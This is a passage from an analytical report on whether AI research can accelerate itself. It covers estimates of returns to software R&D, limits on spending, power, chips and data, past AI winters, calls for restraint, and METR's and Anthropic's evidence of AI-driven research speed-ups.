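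| Field | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Research per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.3× |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.6× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.5× |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.2× |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.9× |

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they don't account for the possibility that the Jones law is wrong or that the number of authors is a poor measure of effort. The highest estimate, for programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, has a particularly weak basis. The researchers derived the programs' rate of improvement by combining a two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

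Counting authors also leaves out compute, and including it can move an estimate of r from well above 1 to below 1. Computer vision efficiency doubled every nine months, and the simple ratio of growth rates, 1.45, implies that the number of authors grew by about 90% a year. Suppose experiment compute accounted for half of the true research effort and grew fourfold a year. Effort would then have grown about 2.7-fold a year, and r would be 0.9 instead of 1.45.

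Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight because the chess data are the best. It also warns that faster hardware may have enabled much of the past progress in software.

### The missing estimate for language models

Erdil and colleagues published no estimate for language models, the systems that matter most here. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that a preliminary, unpublished analysis by Epoch AI found a return at least as high as in computer vision. Forethought's own best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

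Forethought reached this range by starting from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusting it upwards for two reasons. Better training methods multiply the gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. Studies of efficiency also tend to miss entirely new abilities. Forethought thinks each could raise r by up to a factor of two. These adjustments are plausible, but they are based on judgement rather than measurement.

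For comparison, Forethought cites an earlier estimate that r was about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks these figures may be somewhat too high. It also roughly calculates an r of 4 for algorithms of every kind, whose efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. Forethought advises taking this calculation with "an especially large grain of salt".

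All of these figures come from periods when computing power was growing fast. Forethought suspects that researchers found a new set of easy ideas each time larger computers became available. This fits evidence that some of the most important algorithms help more in larger training runs. With fixed compute, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns could diminish much faster. For that case, Forethought lowers its range for r to about 0.5 to 2, so each doubling would take between 1.4 and 4 times as much research as the last.

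### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad argues against rapid self-improvement on the grounds that good ideas have become harder to find in many other fields, and he sees no reason to expect AI research to be different. If each improvement is harder than the last, a self-improving machine's progress should slow, however intelligent it is at the start.

Research productivity in AI, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has probably fallen much faster than in any field they studied. If research effort triples every year while efficiency grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls by two thirds every year, compared with 6.8% for chips. This strongly supports Thorstad's premise.

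The best reply is that falling research productivity doesn't show how steeply returns diminish. In steady growth, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, so a steep fall may mean only that an industry's research effort has grown quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest this may explain why research productivity fell so rapidly in semiconductors. It fell faster for chips than for the US economy, yet returns diminished less steeply for chips, with an r of about 5 compared with 0.3 for the economy. Chipmakers needed only 15% more research for each doubling, which was easy to supply.

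People who expect AI to accelerate its own development generally accept that ideas get harder to find. In one of Forethought's examples, each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research than the last, but progress still speeds up because each doubling also doubles the research AI systems can do. Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds only if returns diminish fast enough to keep r below 1 when AI systems do the research.

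Some causes of falling productivity may also affect AI researchers less than human ones. Each generation of people has to learn a field from the beginning, while every copy of a trained model starts with what the model has learned. Adding identical copies also doesn't lower the average ability of researchers, as recruiting more widely among people can. But identical copies may tend to have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse, and none of these advantages makes the remaining ideas easier to find.

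Thorstad could answer that r might not stay at its historical value. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but does not know how far away that limit is. Its estimated range for r with fixed compute, 0.5 to 2, includes values above and below 1. Past data therefore support Thorstad's claim that AI research gets harder, but they can't show whether it gets harder fast enough to prevent AI from accelerating its own progress.

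## Can the money, chips, power and data behind AI keep growing?

The inputs behind AI can probably keep growing, but not for long at recent rates. If spending on AI tripled every year, it would equal world economic output in less than five years. Money is the nearest limit, because the largest cloud companies' capital spending has grown about three times as fast as the cash their businesses bring in. Slower growth in these inputs would probably delay progress by years rather than end it.

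### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Data on the largest models since early 2025 are sparse. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown more slowly, by Epoch AI's estimate about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

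Leading developers can outpace the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, an increase of about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the AI compute then in operation.

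If their share was 20%, and their compute keeps quadrupling every year while the world's triples, their share will grow by a third each year and pass 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's. Their growth has not slowed to that pace yet. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

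### Running out of economy

AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Once the leading developers can no longer gain share, quadrupling their computing power each year therefore requires total spending to roughly triple each year (4/1.3 ≈ 3).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion in 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives world output as $126.3 trillion, about 153 times as much. If output stood still and spending tripled every year, the number of years, n, until the two were equal would satisfy

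3ⁿ = 153, so n = ln 153/ln 3 ≈ 4.6.

The IMF projects output of $158.4 trillion in 2031, and using that figure postpones the date by only about two months. The table compares tripling with growth of 70% a year, which is closer to the recent pace of spending. The output figures for 2028 to 2030 are based on steady growth between the IMF's projections for 2027 and 2031.

| Year | Spending if it triples yearly ($ trillion) | Spending if it grows 70% yearly ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) |
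|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 126 |
| 2027 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 132 |
| 2028 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 138 |
| 2029 | 22 | 4.1 | 145 |
| 2030 | 67 | 6.9 | 151 |
| 2031 | 201 | 11.8 | 158 |

The starting figure is rough because it includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out many companies, but if it were off by a factor of two, the date would move by only about eight months. Spending would reach a practical limit before then. The world devotes roughly a quarter of its output to investment of every kind, including housing, roads and factories, and AI spending that tripled every year would exceed that share in 2030.

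If spending grew 70% a year, it would take a little over ten years to equal world output, but it would already reach about 7% of output in 2031. That is nearly three times the share that governments now spend on their armed forces. Spending that much is conceivable if the technology earns the money back, but companies could hardly sustain it on the hope of future profits.

Faster economic growth could lift these limits. Epoch AI concludes that fourfold growth in compute could continue only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically. But someone arguing that transformative AI is inevitable can't assume this, because a transformed economy is what they are trying to prove.

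Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the stock of chips has just tripled, so two thirds of it is new, and spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, and its growth rate gradually falls towards 30%. For this reason, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if the growth of compute slows at the end of the decade.

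### Cash, debt and revenue

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. The Next Web (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year, while their cash flow from operations is growing by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

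That is roughly what happened. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, only Microsoft generated enough cash that quarter to cover its capital spending. If capital spending and cash flow each kept growing at its existing rate for two years after they were equal, spending would be 1.9 times cash flow, and lenders and investors would have to supply almost half the money.

Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30, 2026, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In late November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Debt lets companies build before revenue arrives, but it also means construction can stop quickly if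 investors lose confidence.

Whether lenders keep paying depends mostly on revenue. In a securities filing that *Fortune* covered in November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. It also disclosed an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments are 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

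Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than the company's spending on compute has been growing. Another slowdown of the same size would leave a large gap between the two.

Predictions that AI spending would soon reach a financial limit have mostly been wrong so far. According to The Next Web, Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

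### Electricity and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the entire United States. OpenAI forecasts a slower increase, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

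Data center builders have kept up so far. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database compiled from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Many Americans don't want to live near data centers. In *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, Stan (2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states and says that they blocked or delayed as many projects in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. In the second quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

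Outright cancellations are rarer. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in planned investment in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. In the November midterm elections, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centres, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

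These sums overstate the loss relative to $828 billion of annual spending, because a project's value covers several years of construction and developers can often build elsewhere. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, describes record construction in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia as the busiest market. Even so, only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant, and local approval, as well as power, had begun to limit new sites.

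Delays may matter more than cancellations. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) warned in July that up to half of the capacity planned for the year could arrive late. If the year's planned construction would have tripled the world's AI compute, finishing only half of it on time would double compute instead.

### Chips and memory

Chipmakers are still expanding production quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and the switch to a more powerful design doubled their total computing power. But demand has grown even faster. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, whereas the price of a given amount of computing normally falls.

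Memory may be harder to expand, because supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to an estimate by the market researcher IDC. When AI used only a small fraction of production, its purchases could grow tenfold by taking supply from phones and computers. Now they can only double before further growth requires new factories, which take years to build. Using memory more efficiently would ease this limit but not remove it.

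### Text, synthetic data and training environments

Extra compute is most useful with more data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of usable public text written by people. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A developer that started from that amount and used 2.2 times as much text each year would need the whole supply in less than three years.

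Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes through the same text are almost as useful as new text, which would extend the supply by nearly two years. Better algorithms also help. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as more data. This is only partly reassuring, because Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text.

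Synthetic data is a more ambitious way to get more training data. A developer can have a model write thousands of solutions to a mathematics problem, keep the ones that a program confirms are correct, and train the next model on them. Developers can also extend reinforcement learning to longer tasks by training models in simulated workplaces or computer systems, known as training environments.

Both methods replace scarce text with compute and the effort of building reliable checks, so they make data less of a limit but increase the dependence on chips and money. They work best where a program can check the answers, which leaves out much of the work that needs judgment.

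### The effect of slower compute growth on time horizons

How much would a slowdown in compute matter? Whitfill and colleagues answer with a model of METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the Jones law, with experiment compute as the only research input. In steady growth, efficiency then rises at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Suppose also that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, and that training and experiment compute both grow at rate g. The growth rate of the horizon is

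g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g.

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Faster algorithmic progress can't make up the difference, because in this model it depends on compute as well.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers compared small and large versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship between compute and horizon was close to a power law across four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top of that range. The researchers describe this evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

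The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, if the horizon doubled twice a year before 2028 and once a year afterwards, a milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level would arrive one year late, and one ten doublings beyond it would arrive five years late.

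The result changed fairly little when Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The result is much more sensitive to the flattening at the top of the data. If the flattening continues, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability lengthens from two years to seven.

The historical data cannot show that compute caused the growth in time horizons. Both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did other things, such as the number of researchers. Kwa and colleagues thought limits on compute would slow the trend only "somewhat", because companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI researchers will not improve algorithms without more compute.

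Some of the forecast's dates are now outdated. The forecast assumes that horizons double every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three months. Todd's extrapolated horizon of 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is only about two doublings short of a working month, so models will probably reach the 50% milestone before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay progress on longer tasks and higher reliability.

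### The AI winters

Funders have withdrawn from AI twice before, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. Methods that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search multiplied with each added detail. The council then cut its support for AI at most British universities. The US defence research agency DARPA also reduced its support for open-ended AI research in the mid-1970s, under pressure from Congress to fund work with direct military uses.

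Investment in AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from experts. Many companies bought specialised computers to run them. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and by 1987 cheaper general-purpose machines were destroying the market for the specialised ones. DARPA cut its AI budget again, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government effort to build reasoning computers, ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

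Then, as now, funding outpaced results and came mostly from a few funders. At the end of 2025, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a change of plans at a few companies could have a large effect. Today's models also do better on well-defined tasks with checkable answers than on ordinary work, a milder form of the problem Lighthill described.

The biggest difference from the 1970s is that AI now earns money. No AI laboratory then had customers paying it billions of dollars a quarter, and a single funder who lost faith in the field could cut off most of a laboratory's income. A crash today would also leave behind data centres that researchers could rent cheaply, although chips become obsolete much sooner than the railways and optical fibre left by earlier investment booms.

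A new AI winter could be worse than the earlier two in one respect, because a collapse in AI spending would also slow the improvement of hardware. Computers improved rapidly through both earlier winters because other customers paid for better chips, but AI is now among the chip industry's most important sources of demand.

Research continued through both winters. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks. Three years later, during the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten digits. Under the Jones law, the funding cuts delayed later milestones but did not put them out of reach, because they reduced research effort for some years without making it shrink towards zero.

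### Deliberate restraint

People can also choose to stop supplying inputs, as they have with other technologies. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, then resumed them under safety rules agreed at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after 1978 because of high costs and public opposition.

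These cases show that a technology's usefulness doesn't guarantee its development, but they also show that some countries can carry on with a technology while others hold back. France built most of its reactors after 1978, and China later built many more. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

Calls for restraint in AI have had little effect on the leading companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused. A second statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The campaign against data centres has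 stopped more construction than either appeal, though many of its supporters care more about electricity bills, water and noise than about AI itself. In November 2026 some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

The usual objection is that competition makes restraint unlikely. Each company or country might prefer that everyone slow down, but would rather continue if its rivals do. Chalmers heard this view at West Point, and it describes the behaviour of AI companies since 2023 quite well.

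Whether the objection also applies to an agreement between governments depends on how well they can detect cheating. A leading AI developer is easier to watch than a weapons laboratory, because it needs enormous data centres visible from space and chips that only a few companies can make. Competitors are also less closely matched in computing power than some people claim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

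Algorithmic progress would gradually undermine such an agreement. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs a one-gigawatt data centre to train today would need only about four megawatts after five years, and a data centre that small is easy to hide. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limit on computing power or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a large data centre.

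## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is very probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. AI helps researchers most with writing code and running experiments, and less with deciding which experiments to run.

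### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure how much AI helps is to randomize when people may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

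That result is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
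| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

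Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

The refusals suggest that developers find AI valuable, but they are weak evidence of its effect on speed, since developers in the first trial also believed AI sped them up and METR's measurements contradicted them. Tasks have also become harder to time, because developers who run several AI agents at once, or do other work while an agent runs, can't easily say how long each task took.

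### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover more kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value.

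Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of eight. That is eight times as fast, but if the project hardly needed the chart, the research has barely advanced.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

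The survey suggests a rising trend. Respondents put their gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. But they estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's first trial measured a slowdown at that time, although among different people.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

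Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised a smaller survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

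The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out the effect on research from the amount of code instead. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work:

Y = c^β n^(1−β).

Y is a researcher's output, c is the amount of code, n is the amount of everything else, such as reading and planning experiments, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^β. If β is one half, that factor is √8, or about 2.8. It changes by no more than about 3% even if code substitutes for other work considerably better or worse than the formula assumes.

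The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a similar task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very rough. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the formula gives a 2.1-fold gain. Researchers may also use AI to write code that adds little to their research, which they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding tools alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

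In Anthropic's tests of research skills, models have improved most on tasks where someone else sets the goal. In one such test, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up by about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

AI agents have also carried out a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap between a strong model supervised by a weaker one and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

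To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the human had chosen badly in all of these cases. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

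Coding has become fast enough that other steps now cause the delays. Anthropic's engineers produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more new ideas than they can pursue.

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its own research. In September 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents contributed to the research.

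How much agents speed up research depends heavily on how often they succeed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 155 minutes | 1.2× |
| 50% | 110 minutes | 1.6× |
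| 75% | 65 minutes | 2.8× |

Each additional 25 percentage points therefore adds more to the speed-up than the previous 25. The real speed-up could be larger if failed attempts are still useful, or smaller if mistakes are hard to spot.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI is making research more productive, important results should appear more often. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Public records avoid the biases of self-reports, but the number of discoveries they contain also depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to publish. Leading AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so their progress may not appear in the public record.

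METR next studied one of those companies, Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try those models itself.

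METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Most of the team still judged a doubling likely, partly because of evidence they could not publish.

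Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased internal models continue the faster trend, which makes a one-time jump less plausible.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

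AI still contributed mostly through human researchers. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

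Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

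Several facts make it less likely that METR simply accepted a flattering story. Its own first trial had found that AI slowed developers down, and according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected much acceleration. METR also went further than Anthropic had in public. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic called a factor of two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

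### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the fact that effective compute depends on training compute as well as algorithms.

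Let g_C be the old growth rate of training compute and g_A that of algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute used to grow at g_C + g_A. For this total to double while training compute keeps its old pace, efficiency must grow at

2(g_C + g_A) − g_C = g_C + 2g_A,

which is 2 + g_C/g_A times its old rate. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must triple. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and about AI's share of it.

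Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and experiment compute, E, matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

L^(1/2) E^(1/2).

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, making AI progress 2 to 3 times faster requires researchers to do 4 to 9 times as much work, because the labour needed grows with the square of the acceleration.

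The required speed-up then keeps growing, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year until AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency now grows ninefold a year. Under the Jones law with λ and β equal to 1, research effort must double immediately and then also grow ninefold a year. After six months, it must be 2 × √3, or about 3.5, times as high as it would have been without AI. If the whole increase comes from labour, the labour speed-up must rise from fourfold to twelvefold over those six months.

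Cotra concludes that the speed-up at Anthropic may now be about tenfold, but stresses that this is very uncertain. A tenfold speed-up would be like each researcher doing everything, from thinking to typing, ten times faster. That is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result depends heavily on how large the acceleration is. The table applies Cotra's method to METR's estimates, assuming that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally. It leaves out the extra speed-up needed as ideas get harder to find.

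| Overall acceleration | Labour speed-up if AI caused all of it | Labour speed-up if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest estimate) | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 3.2× | 2.7× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 7.8× | 6.0× |
| 2.9× (highest estimate) | 23× | 16× |

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up fits Anthropic's informal polls, in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. But staff answered by clicking emoji in the company's chat system, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The polls also have the weaknesses of other self-reports.

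Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring is much lower. On Cotra's assumptions, it implies that algorithmic progress would be about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Both estimates could be right, because Kwa counted only the effect of coding tools and models have improved since then. But that would require a very large gain within months or substantial help from AI with work other than coding. Alternatively, something besides AI may have contributed more to the acceleration than METR thought.

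### Other explanations

Anthropic's index may exaggerate the acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, they explain some of the apparent acceleration. Progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like a lasting change. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly solved, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

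Most tasks in the index are also well specified, with results that a program or a model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so better training methods could raise the scores quickly without a similar improvement in open-ended work. This would still be real progress, but a doubling on the index would then be a poor guide to progress in research judgement.

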